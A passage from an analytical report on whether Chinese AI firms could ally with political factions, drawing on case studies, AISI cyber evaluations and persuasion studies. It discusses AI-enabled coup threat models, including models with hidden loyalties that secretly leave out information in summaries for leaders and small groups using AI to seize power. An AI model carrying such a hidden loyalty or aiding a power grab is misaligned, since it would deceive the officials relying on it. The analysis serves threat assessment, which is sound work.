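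In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported a further reason, in an article republished by Kanebridge News. More than a dozen officials and government advisers told the newspaper that a central investigation into Ant's ownership had found that the prospectus obscured some politically connected investors. One was Boyu Capital, a private equity firm co-founded by Jiang Zhicheng, a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Another was an investment group controlled by Li Botan, whose father-in-law, Jia Qinglin, was a former Politburo Standing Committee member with strong ties to Jiang Zemin.

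Boyu invested in Ant indirectly. It set up a Shanghai subsidiary, which invested in a Shanghai investment firm, which in turn put money into the Beijing private equity company that bought the shares. The Beijing company held nearly 1% of Ant, worth up to about $3 billion at the expected valuation of more than $300 billion, though it isn't clear how much of this belonged to Boyu. Ant's prospectus named the Beijing company but not Boyu. Ant said it had fully disclosed its shareholding structure in the prospectus and in public business records.

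Some evidence suggests that Xi wanted to deny these families the money. The investigation began before Ma's speech, so the speech can't be the whole explanation. On the day Ma spoke, a deputy governor of the central bank publicly criticised companies with complex ownership that had moved into finance, and people close to the bank said he had Ant in mind. Many of Jiang Zemin's allies had already fallen in Xi's anti-corruption campaign.

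However, a regulator might object to hidden owners whoever their grandfathers were. The listing would also have enriched the national pension fund, the sovereign wealth fund and China's largest insurers, none of which were Xi's opponents. And Boyu had made a great deal of money from Alibaba's New York listing in 2014, when Xi was already in power, without anyone stopping it. (Xi's position was weaker then, so he may simply have been unable to object.)

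Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* calls the story well sourced, but argues that it "feels like spin" by officials who wanted to explain an embarrassing decision to a foreign audience. One banker thought financial regulators were keen to make their work look consistent with Xi's political aims. Some of the information, such as Boyu's part in Ant's 2018 fundraising, was already known. On balance, the identity of the shareholders was probably one reason for the halt, but there is too little evidence to call it the main one.

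The halt is better evidence of the centre's power. Ma had offered state investors stakes in Ant to reduce the pressure from regulators, and people familiar with the matter said this helped the company get its listing approved in a month. The investors' goodwill helped while ordinary officials were making the decision. Then Xi himself ordered the halt, according to government sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in Na's *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun*. If any of Ant's powerful shareholders tried to save the listing, they failed.

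Even so, the centre acted very late. The application got through several levels of regulators before anyone at the top objected, which is surprising if the ownership was such a political problem. The delay is consistent with Zhang's argument that China's leaders are short of information about the companies they regulate.

Ant depended on its well-connected shareholders and let them share in its profits in the hope of easier treatment. Alipay's records of what more than a billion people bought and borrowed would have been its most valuable asset to a politician, but there is no report that Ant offered any shareholder access to them.

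Documents seen by The Guardian (2025) suggest that the state later enlisted Jack Ma to press a businessman in France to come home and help purge a senior official. The authorities had also arrested the businessman's sister. If the documents are genuine, the people who already had power over Ma used his personal contacts in elite politics.

### Guo Wengui and Ma Jian

Guo Wengui, who made his money in property rather than technology, apparently had the help of a security agency for years, and a court confirmed part of this account. His partner was Ma Jian, who became a vice-minister of state security in 2006 and ran counter-espionage.

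Most of the detail comes from a 2015 investigation by the Chinese magazine Caixin, which ChinaFile published in English as *Tycoon Said to Bring Down a Deputy Mayor*. The investigation relies heavily on unnamed sources and on Qu Long, a former business partner who had turned against Guo.

In 2002 one of Guo's companies bought land near Beijing's planned Olympic park for 360 million yuan. The city revoked its rights in 2005, claiming that the company hadn't paid in full. Liu Zhihua, the deputy mayor responsible for land, refused to help Guo, and in May 2006 the city sold the plot to other buyers for 1.76 billion yuan. Two weeks later investigators detained Liu for corruption.

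According to Caixin's sources, Guo had given the central authorities a 60-minute video of Liu making corrupt deals and having affairs, and Ma had helped him get it. The city cancelled the sale in September. Guo's company then recovered the land at the 2002 price, about 1.4 billion yuan below what the other buyers had agreed to pay.

If this account is right, Guo and Ma got a deputy mayor removed without having authority over him. They only had to send the right evidence to top leaders, and the CCDI then acted against him. So people can use a lever they don't officially hold, provided that they control what its holder learns.

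Guo next targeted a brokerage, Minzu Securities. Qu claimed that state security officials wrote letters "in the name of national security" asking the aviation authorities and a state airport company to sell their shares cheaply to Zenith, another of Guo's companies. A source in the securities industry said that ministry officials also visited other large shareholders, and that they were friendly, described Zenith as their partner and hoped for lower prices. In 2011 Zenith, the only bidder, bought 61.25% of Minzu for 1.6 billion yuan.

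Qu reported all this to the CCDI. He later wrote that Guo then phoned and threatened him, and knew everything in the report. In March 2011 police from Hebei province detained Qu in Beijing on suspicion of illegally holding guns. His family said a state security official had come with the police. Guo completed the share purchase the next day. A month later a court sentenced Qu to 15 years in prison for embezzlement.

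Ma's trial supports the central claim about Minzu. After he had spent four years in detention, a court in Dalian found that he and Guo had colluded between 2008 and 2014 to force the sale of the brokerage's shares, and that he had taken 109 million yuan in bribes from associates, including Guo. The court sentenced him to life in prison, according to South China Morning Post's *One of China’s former top spy chiefs gets life sentence*. Ma confessed and didn't appeal. The verdict matches what Caixin had reported years earlier, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Chinese courts don't contradict the Party in cases like this.

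Some of the most striking claims come from an April 2017 video in which a man who appears to be Ma confesses. The China Project's *A propaganda campaign against exiled businessman Guo Wengui* (2017) says he described several favours, such as wiretapping one of Guo's rivals for a year and freezing a bank account. Gan's *How a powerful tycoon had a Chinese spy master in his pocket* adds that the agency allegedly had a rival jailed and threatened a journalist. The video deserves little trust on its own because Ma was in custody when it appeared, and the authorities were running a publicity campaign against Guo, who was about to give an interview accusing leaders' families of corruption.

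Gan reported in 2015 that Guo denied conspiring with Ma. But Guo later admitted to a close relationship with security officials and to paying for private jets and surveillance equipment, according to The China Project's *Who is Guo Wengui?*. He is also an unreliable witness. DW's *US* (2026) reports that an American judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison in June 2026 for defrauding investors of more than $1 billion.

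The relationship went well beyond dependence, because Guo seems to have bought regular use of a ministry's powers. It doesn't count as leakage either, since he ran his companies himself. But it differed from an alliance in that Ma supplied most of the capability and Guo used it against his own commercial rivals. There is no public evidence that Ma used Guo's money to gain power over other leaders.

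Caixin's sources said that Guo secretly filmed officials enjoying themselves at his properties so that he could blackmail them. This comes closer to alliance because such recordings would be very useful to a faction, but the sources describe him using them only to help his business.

The case does show that a businessman and a security official can keep a corrupt bargain going for at least six years. The bargain broke down soon after Guo quarrelled with Li You, the head of a state-owned company, who accused Guo in a letter to the authorities. Investigators detained Li and Ma in January 2015, when Guo was already abroad.

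### Chen Jining and Shanghai's AI firms

Of these cases, only the fall of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, directly involves today's AI developers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told taz that Chen was probably better connected to the important people in leading AI companies and laboratories than any other top politician. As mayor of Beijing, Chen had founded an AI research academy that, according to taz, produced the founders of Moonshot.

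Chen took over in Shanghai in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and made AI central to the city's economic strategy. The city pursued this mainly through its investment company, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment. In October 2024 the company signed cooperation agreements with StepFun and MiniMax. It also signed preliminary investment agreements with Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers, and seven other start-ups.

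The investment company later became a shareholder in StepFun. By August 2026 the investment company managed 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan, according to its website. One was the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund, which the city financed almost entirely. That fund had approved 5.3 billion yuan of investments by the end of April 2026. Shanghai had created a separate AI fund of 22.5 billion yuan.

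These figures come from a Reuters report of 4 December 2026, carried by The Standard (2026), which also describes Chen's personal role. Two people told Reuters that local investors called him "the headmaster" because he promoted start-ups founded by graduates of Tsinghua, the university he once led. Another person said that nearly every AI company in Shanghai wanted his help with meeting investors or showing its technology at industry events. A week before his fall, he attended a meeting on technology financing and met the chairman of the national pension fund.

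The CCDI has not disclosed the allegations behind the investigation it announced on 24 November, or whether they relate to Chen's technology policies. He was the fourth Politburo member to come under investigation since 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026). There is no sign that any of the companies he had helped spoke up for him.

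StepFun and Infinigence suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong shortly after the announcement, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. Two people also told Reuters that the securities regulator was reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the Future Industries Fund. The fund replied that some of this information "did not reflect the actual situation" but didn't explain what was wrong. Reuters found no wrongdoing by any of the companies it named. No result of the review or new listing date for either firm seems to have become public since.

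The timing suggests that Chen's fall was the main reason for the suspensions, but other reasons are possible. Beijing had been tightening its rules for overseas listings by companies with offshore structures, and StepFun was still unwinding its own in April. The Hong Kong market was also getting worse before the investigation became public. TMTPost's *港股IPO大撤单* described a wave of withdrawn listings on 10 November, including one by a drug company that had called off its debut and returned investors' money because of market conditions.

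Infinigence reportedly didn't aim to list until the first half of 2027, though Reuters couldn't verify this, so a short pause might do it little harm. It is also unclear whether the regulator told the two companies to stop or they stopped as a precaution.

The Tsinghua ties are real, but how much they mattered is unclear. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, studied computer science at Tsinghua, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper. But he became chairman only in January 2026, more than a year after StepFun signed its agreement with the city's investment company, so his degree can't explain that agreement. He also co-founded his first company, the facial recognition firm Megvii, in 2011, a year before Chen became Tsinghua's president. The two men may still have a personal connection, but a shared university is weak evidence of one, as it was for the supposed Tsinghua faction among officials.

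StepFun had other backers, so it can probably survive a delayed listing. In May 2026 it was about to complete a funding round of nearly $2.5 billion, with money from Tencent and a Hong Kong government investment company, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Two of Reuters' sources said the trouble didn't extend to all of Shanghai's technology firms, and some delays would ease once the city had a new leader. If they are right, the firms' access to state money depended partly on who held Chen's office, and a successor with the same economic goals could restore it.

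The public evidence suggests that StepFun and Infinigence depended on Chen but were not allied with him. They got investment, introductions and publicity, and Chen got a successful AI industry in his city, which would have helped his chances of promotion. There is no evidence that either firm gave him data, software or computing power to use against another leader. He also supported the whole local industry, while an alliance would more likely involve one or two firms and much secrecy.

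The suspensions matter because the firms apparently suffered for a relationship that almost every Shanghai AI company wanted. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters that this was "basically an unavoidable risk" in China, since investigators examine every major project of an official who falls. Neil Thomas of Bloomberg Economics also warned, in Business Standard, that ties to a leader can turn from an advantage into a reason for scrutiny. A firm may therefore suffer some of the consequences of an alliance without having joined one, which would change what it has to lose.

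### How close the cases come to alliance

The public evidence does not establish an alliance in any of these four cases. It best supports a relationship of dependence, though its quality varies a great deal.

| Case | Relation | What the officials or their families gained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Sun Lijun | Suspected leakage | Possibly WeChat data | Unnamed sources; Tencent denies it |
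| Ant Group | Dependence | A chance to profit from the listing | Company records for the stakes; unnamed officials for the political motive |
| Guo Wengui and Ma Jian | Corrupt exchange, short of alliance | Bribes | A court verdict for the bribes and the share sale; mostly unnamed sources for the rest |
| Chen Jining, StepFun and Infinigence | Dependence | Local growth and probably prestige | Government records for the support; unnamed sources for the suspended listings |

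Cases like these come to light mainly when an official falls from power. An alliance that kept its patron in power would probably stay secret, because nobody could investigate him. Even after an arrest, the Party may hide the most alarming part of a case. So the lack of a documented alliance is only moderate evidence that none has existed.

The third premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Chinese businesses have often given money to powerful officials, and one technology employee may have given data. If the Party's accusations are true, Sun Lijun had both a faction and police powers. Guo Wengui had a lasting bargain with a security official, and StepFun and Infinigence had advanced technology. But there is no public case of a company's managers using such technology to help a faction.

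## What decisive AI would give a faction

The fourth premise is that decisive AI would be an unusually strong factional resource. An impressive system isn't enough. It would have to meet four conditions, even if the firm were willing to offer it:

1. Usefulness: it helps one group of leaders beat another.
2. Exclusivity: the rival group has nothing as good.
3. Secrecy: the firm can supply it without the centre finding out.
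4. Irreplaceability: the centre can't quickly get an equivalent elsewhere.

A rival's lack of such a system doesn't help the faction for long if the centre can order another developer to provide one next week. The four conditions also have to hold for the same use. A system that is excellent at hacking but easy to notice when it hacks doesn't qualify just because it can also secretly draft speeches that change nothing.

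A faction seems most likely to use decisive AI in the five ways listed in this table. Nobody has measured any of them in Chinese politics, so the entries are judgements about the situation at the end of 2026.

| Use | Useful? | Exclusive? | Secret? | Irreplaceable? | Old or new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding compromising information | Yes | Only with private data | Probably | No | Extends files and informers |
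| Persuasion | A little | No | Probably | No | Extends lobbying and propaganda |
| Cyber operations | Yes | Briefly at best | Doubtful | Doubtful | Extends wiretapping |
| Replacing officials | In part | Only with a large lead or a hidden loyalty | More so than human staff | Possibly | Mostly new |
| Economic results | Slowly | No | Not needed | No | Extends local growth records |

### Finding compromising information

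Chinese politicians and businessmen already use compromising information against one another, as Guo Wengui reportedly did with his video of a Beijing deputy mayor. AI would mainly help a faction read and connect records. Bank transfers, property deeds and company filings can show that an official's relatives are suspiciously rich, but a faction can't hire fifty accountants to piece them together without attracting attention. An AI system could do much of that work for a handful of people.

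Getting the records is harder than reading them. An ordinary model would serve a faction well if it could see the CCDI's files. Without such files, even the best model in China would have only public documents to analyze. The exception is a developer whose customers send it confidential records. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot handled police records and surveillance footage this way. Such a firm could have exclusive information even if its model were no better than anyone else's.

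The AI's mistakes are another problem, because a false accusation against a senior leader could ruin the accuser. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports the November results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that includes a test of how well models avoid making things up. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro clearly led the mainland models on this test with 67.78 points, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.19. A faction would still need trusted people to check what the system found.

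The centre could easily use AI in the same way, since its investigators have better records than any faction and can call on any developer. But a faction might only need to find the evidence first and pass it to the investigators or to Xi, who reportedly already receives such material from competing sub-factions. This is probably the most practical of the five uses, although it works only against rivals whom Xi is willing to give up.

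### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study run largely by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It includes four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

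The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 to 6 points more than that, depending on how the researchers pooled the data. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

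The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Accuracy mattered surprisingly little, since participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the effect on donations had disappeared. The AI's effect in the political conversations, held five to ten months earlier, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer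 detectable.

The decay might not matter to a faction, because a leadership crisis can be over in weeks. The difference in audience would be a bigger problem. The participants did not know their persuaders and had almost nothing at stake, whereas a Politburo member deciding whether to abandon a colleague is thinking about his own freedom and has probably known everyone involved for years. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. It would also be hard to present 37 claims to someone who reads a two-page memo and decides in private.

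Persuading the public would be easier, but the public doesn't choose China's leaders, and the censors could remove a campaign they disliked. The capability also wouldn't be exclusive. The experiments used six models from four American companies, including ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, so a rival faction could presumably get something comparable from any leading Chinese developer.

### Cyber operations

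Hacking would extend the surveillance that police in Chongqing reportedly did with wiretaps, and it could reach far beyond one city's telephone network. AI models have quickly become better at hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

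Chinese models are some way behind the best. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them privately. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

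A longer test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as an American model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. Based on both kinds of test, the institute estimated that the Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

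The gap may have widened again for the most dangerous skills. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had seen. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was still significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

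These tests give little evidence of whether a model can avoid detection, which a faction would care about most. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A faction that hacked a Politburo member's office would face some of the best defenders in China, and a single detected attempt could hurt it more than a hundred successful ones would help. The reported discovery of the tap on Hu Jintao's call seems to have hurt Bo Xilai this way.

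The centre also has its own hackers, who could use the same models for defence. And leaders who feared surveillance could stop using computers for anything sensitive. Hua Guofeng's allies arranged the arrests of 1976 mostly in private conversations.

### Replacing officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more ambitious argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many other people, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Those people can refuse, stall or reveal the plan, and fear of this deters many attempts. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group could seize power without them, and this check would disappear.

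"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself, for example in strategy, weapons design or cyber attack.

The argument only partly applies to a contest inside a ruling party, because such contests already need few people. The arrests of the Gang of Four depended on particular men, such as Wang Dongxing, who commanded the guards. An AI system could have drafted the plan, but it couldn't have given the guards an order they would follow or voted in the Politburo. AI can replace people who are needed for their work much more easily than people who are needed for their authority.

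Still, a smaller staff would make a conspiracy safer. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is about 36% with fifty people (0.98⁵⁰) and about 90% with five. These numbers are illustrative and somewhat overstate AI's advantage, because the firm's engineers would also know about the conspiracy. AI would not have saved Bo from Wang Lijun either. It could have replaced the technicians, but Bo would still have needed someone he trusted to run the surveillance system.

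A model with a hidden loyalty seems to suit Chinese politics best, because the top leaders already depend on others for their information. If ministries used one firm's model to summarise reports for the leaders, a version that secretly left out bad news about certain officials could shape what the leaders knew. A local official can already mislead Beijing about his own province, but it would be new for one person to influence what many ministries read. A rival with an equally good model would lack this influence, because the ministries wouldn't be using that model. There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has done this, and a ministry might well notice the omissions if it compared the summaries with the original reports or with another firm's summaries.

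### Economic results

The fifth use is legal and needs no secrecy. A firm can improve its patron's chances of promotion by helping the local economy grow, as Shanghai's AI companies presumably did for Chen Jining. In the promotion model of Francois and colleagues, such growth can even win the patron support from other factions.

But this help comes slowly, and rival leaders can get it too, since Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen also have leading technology firms. The centre has no need to replace the resource, because it also benefits from the growth. Chen's fall suggests that good economic results don't protect a leader once he is under investigation. They might help a patron reach the Politburo Standing Committee, where he could offer the firm much more, but they wouldn't decide a confrontation.

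### What officers expect

All of these uses assume that the side with better tools tends to win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh gives a reason to doubt this in *Seizing power*. He studied 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, and concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone tries to end up on the same side as everyone else.

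A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer gains *W* if he backs the winner and loses *L* if he backs the loser. He also gets some satisfaction, *b*, from supporting the current leader, whom he prefers. If *q* is the chance he gives the challengers, he should join them when

*q* > 1/2 + *b* / (2(*W* + *L*)).

When little is at stake, his preference matters a great deal. But if *b* is only a tenth of *W* + *L*, he should change sides as soon as he thinks the challengers have more than a 55% chance. Their chance depends on how many officers join them, so they can win because officers believe they are winning. Australian Outlook notes that Singh calls creating this impression "making a fact".

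The Soviet coup of August 1991 is his most striking case. Senior commanders backed the plotters, who had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that the plotters were isolated and that their troops were deserting, and the plotters called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup. Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that this broadcast defeated it.

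If he is right, a secret tool has a serious weakness, because officers can't be impressed by a capability they have never heard of. Once a faction tells them about it, the centre may hear too. A system that raised a faction's real chance of winning from 45% to 60% might not win over any officers if nobody outside the faction knew about it. The faction would do better to use AI to learn which officials were wavering, approach them in the right order, and show each one that others had already joined. Convincing forgeries might help briefly, but once officials knew that forgeries were common, they might trust only orders given in person, which would favour whoever already had authority over the guards.

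Orbach objects to Singh's account, pointing out that seven of the eight cases Singh examined in depth were in Ghana and that ideology can decide what officers think is possible. When junior officers rebelled in Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided commanders considered joining them until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt, after which nobody important could support them. Turkey's plotters seized a major television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz makes a related objection in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. She suspects that plotters may fail to get a convincing message out because the government they are attacking is popular or legitimate, in which case the message isn't the real cause of the coup's failure.

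The Japanese case is probably the closest to China under Xi. As long as Xi can speak and officials expect one another to obey him, it is hard to see how a better model would change those expectations. If he died or fell seriously ill, officials would be much less sure whom others would obey, and even a small advantage in information could matter.

### The gaps between Chinese firms

How exclusive a faction's advantage would be depends on how far its allied firm leads other Chinese firms, and public evidence at the end of 2026 suggests that no firm leads by much. On Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, three Chinese firms were almost level in late November. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 1,488 points, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 1,484 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 1,482, with margins of error of four or five points. On Arena's scale,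 a six-point lead means winning about 51% of votes.

SuperCLUE shows wider gaps. It tests five skills, including mathematical reasoning and programming by AI agents, and HK01 reports these totals:

| Model | Developer | SuperCLUE total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 73.62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 61.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 58.95 |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu | 50.66 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | ByteDance | 42.06 |

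ByteDance is far behind on this measure, but DeepSeek is within three points of Moonshot. The difference between the two rankings isn't surprising, since a hard test can reveal differences in quality that users often miss when comparing two good answers. Neither ranking measures what a faction would need.

If the leading firm allied with a faction, the central leadership could also turn to several other firms for something nearly as good. After Moonshot released a model in November 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily, says that a wider group of developers is increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of labs.

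Open release makes exclusive access even harder to keep. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival faction or the discipline inspectors can run the same system. AISI stresses that the developer can't take the model back and that users can often remove its safeguards easily. Running it is also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

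A faction that can download a model has no reason to share power with the company that made it, unless the faction needs the company's engineers, its private data or a better version that the company has not released.

American models are ahead of all of these, but they would be risky to use for secret work because their developers may read the requests. If a faction used one to plot against a colleague, its questions could end up in a report like the one Anthropic published in September.

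### What could restore exclusivity

The simplest way for a firm to regain exclusivity is to stop publishing its best models, and Alibaba may be starting to do this. In August 2026 it said it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, a first for one of its top models. Three months later it launched a preview of Qwen4-Max only by subscription and announced no plan to open it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Its reasons are probably commercial. Qwen4-Max has a real lead over other Chinese firms' models in web design and programming, though this skill is of little use to a faction. On Arena's ranking for it, Qwen4-Max had 1,751 points and the next Chinese firm's best model had 1,683, which implies that Qwen4-Max would win about 60% of votes between the two.

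Scarce computing power could also slow the firms trying to catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also describes tighter American defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Both problems hold back Chinese developers, but not necessarily equally. A firm that had a large stock of chips, or used Huawei's chips well, could pull ahead. If AI also sped up AI research, as *AI 2027* imagines, the leader's advantage might grow instead of fading.

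Public rankings cover only models that firms let outsiders use, so they would miss the most important kind of lead. A developer could finish a much better system and keep it inside the company for months, and the centre might learn of it only if someone at the firm reported it.

The firm's AI lead would have to come at the right time. Only four weeks passed between Mao's death and the arrest of the Gang of Four, so even a short lead could cover an entire crisis. But if a firm were clearly ahead for two months of every year and a crisis began at a random moment, the chance of it beginning during the lead would be one in six. A faction that could choose when to act would have better odds, but it could not choose the timing of a crisis caused by a leader's natural death.

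No Chinese firm is publicly known to have AI that meets all four conditions for any of the five uses. The fourth premise therefore describes a possible future in which one firm keeps a much better model to itself or has hidden access to the government's systems. Even then, its AI would probably help a faction most when officials were already unsure whom to obey.

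## Why a firm and a faction might make a bargain, and why it might fail

The fifth premise is that a firm and a faction could make a bargain and keep it. Making it is probably easier than keeping it. Chinese businesspeople and officials have often traded favours, but most were small enough that either side could stop without losing much. An alliance over decisive AI would be a single, very large favour, and neither side could go to court if the other cheated.

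### What each side could offer

Protection is the most valuable thing a faction can offer a firm. A patron might persuade the CAC to drop an inquiry or talk a provincial police chief out of opening one. He couldn't honestly promise much more, because a determined centre would usually have other ways to act against the firm that he didn't control.

Warning of an investigation is much cheaper. The patron needs only a friend among the investigators and a safe way to pass on a message. A founder who hears in time can destroy records or leave the country. (Guo Wengui was abroad when investigators detained Ma Jian, though it is unclear whether anyone had warned him.)

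Contracts are the most open part of the bargain. A ministry or province can legally buy AI services, which pays the firm, supplies it with data and gives the two sides an innocent reason to meet. The faction could also promise a share of power after it wins, such as a monopoly on government AI. Only this part of the bargain is beyond what an ordinary friendly official can provide, and the firm can't check in advance whether the faction will keep its promise.

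In return, the firm offers its capability, either by handing over a copy of its model or by running the model on its own servers. If the faction gets a copy, it needs the firm afterwards only for updates and advice. If the firm runs the model, the faction depends on the firm every day, and the firm can read every request. The firm would want to keep the model and the faction would want a copy, so they would have to settle this early.

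Each side would also have trouble judging the other. Official titles can greatly overstate a politician's influence, as Zhang Chunqiao's posts in the army did in 1976, and few politicians can tell a very good AI system from a fairly good one. The two sides could test each other with small trades, such as a quicker permit in return for an analysis of some company records, but every trial leaves evidence.

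### The firm's other choices

Nearly every firm would do better to serve the centre than to ally with a faction. The centre can provide the same contracts and permits, and it is a stronger protector than any faction. The main exception is a firm that expects the centre to take it over. A founder who expected nationalisation of the kind imagined in *AI 2027* might reasonably think that he would lose his company if he stayed loyal. Fear of losing the firm may therefore be a stronger motive for an alliance than ambition.

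A firm could also stay neutral by selling the same products to everyone and asking for no political favours. This may have helped protect Fang Binxing when Bo Xilai fell. It would work less well in a leadership crisis, when both sides might demand the firm's help and treat a refusal as hostility.

A firm that courts several patrons can turn to the others if one falls, but it is also more likely to have a patron who falls. If each patron independently has a 10% chance of coming under investigation, a firm with three patrons faces a 27% chance that at least one will.

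### What political ties are worth

The best evidence on the value of a tie to top leaders comes from land sales, in which local governments are the only sellers. *Busting the princelings* (Chen and Kung, 2019) compares what firms paid in more than a million sales between 2004 and 2016. Chen and Kung used online sources to identify firms with ties to relatives of Politburo members, and matched these firms to the land ministry's records. They compared sales in the same city and year for the same type of use, and controlled for the quality and size of the land, the method of sale, and the buyer's size and ownership. Connected firms might still have bought in worse neighbourhoods, so Chen and Kung repeated the analysis using only land within 500 metres of a plot that a connected firm had bought.

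The connected firms paid between 55.4% and 59.9% less than other firms. Provincial Party secretaries who gave these discounts were 23.4% more likely to be promoted to the national leadership. The secretaries probably gave the discounts to gain the goodwill of the powerful relatives of people connected to the firms.

The discount holds up after a large correction to the data. *Are Princelings Truly Busted?* (Manso 2025) found that almost a third of the rows were exact copies of other rows, including about half of the rows for connected firms. Some copies were real sales of identical neighbouring plots, but many listed a single plot more than once. Removing the copies reduced the discount within 500 metres only from 57.0% to 55.3%. The corrected estimates imply a discount of about 44% for a tie to an ordinary Politburo member and about 64% for a tie to a member of the Standing Committee. Whether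 the relative had retired made no clear difference.

The promotion result is less certain, because the published data leave out the variable that connects sales to officials, and Manso couldn't recalculate it.

Ties were worth much less where the centre was paying attention. Chen and Kung found that the discount shrank by 42.6 percentage points in provinces that central inspectors had visited, and by 31.5 points where Xi had appointed a new Party secretary. The corrected data give almost the same figures. But in those data, the extra land that connected firms bought was already declining in 2011, before Xi's campaign began, so the campaign may not explain all of the change.

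These sales suggest that politicians and firms can keep unwritten bargains for years. But an AI alliance would be harder to sustain, because relatives have reasons to trust each other that a founder and a Politburo member usually lack, and because each land sale was a small favour that a party secretary could decide not to repeat.

There is less evidence on what happens to firms when their patrons fall out of favour. *The Price of Power*, by Nikhil Kalyanpur, summarises a study by Griffin and colleagues of 408 listed firms whose executives came under investigation between 2012 and 2019. Firms with local political connections were more likely to be investigated, while those with ties to the central elite were less likely to be. This may be because investigators were tracing local officials' networks, or because firms with strong local ties were more corrupt.

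The campaign seems to have done little wider damage. Chen and Zhong (2017), in *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, estimate that an inspection visit reduced the capital of newly registered businesses by 0.9%, mostly in sectors prone to corruption, such as construction. Investors' mild reaction to Bo's fall is consistent with this, but a founder who allied with a faction would risk Xu Ming's fate.

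### When a firm would join

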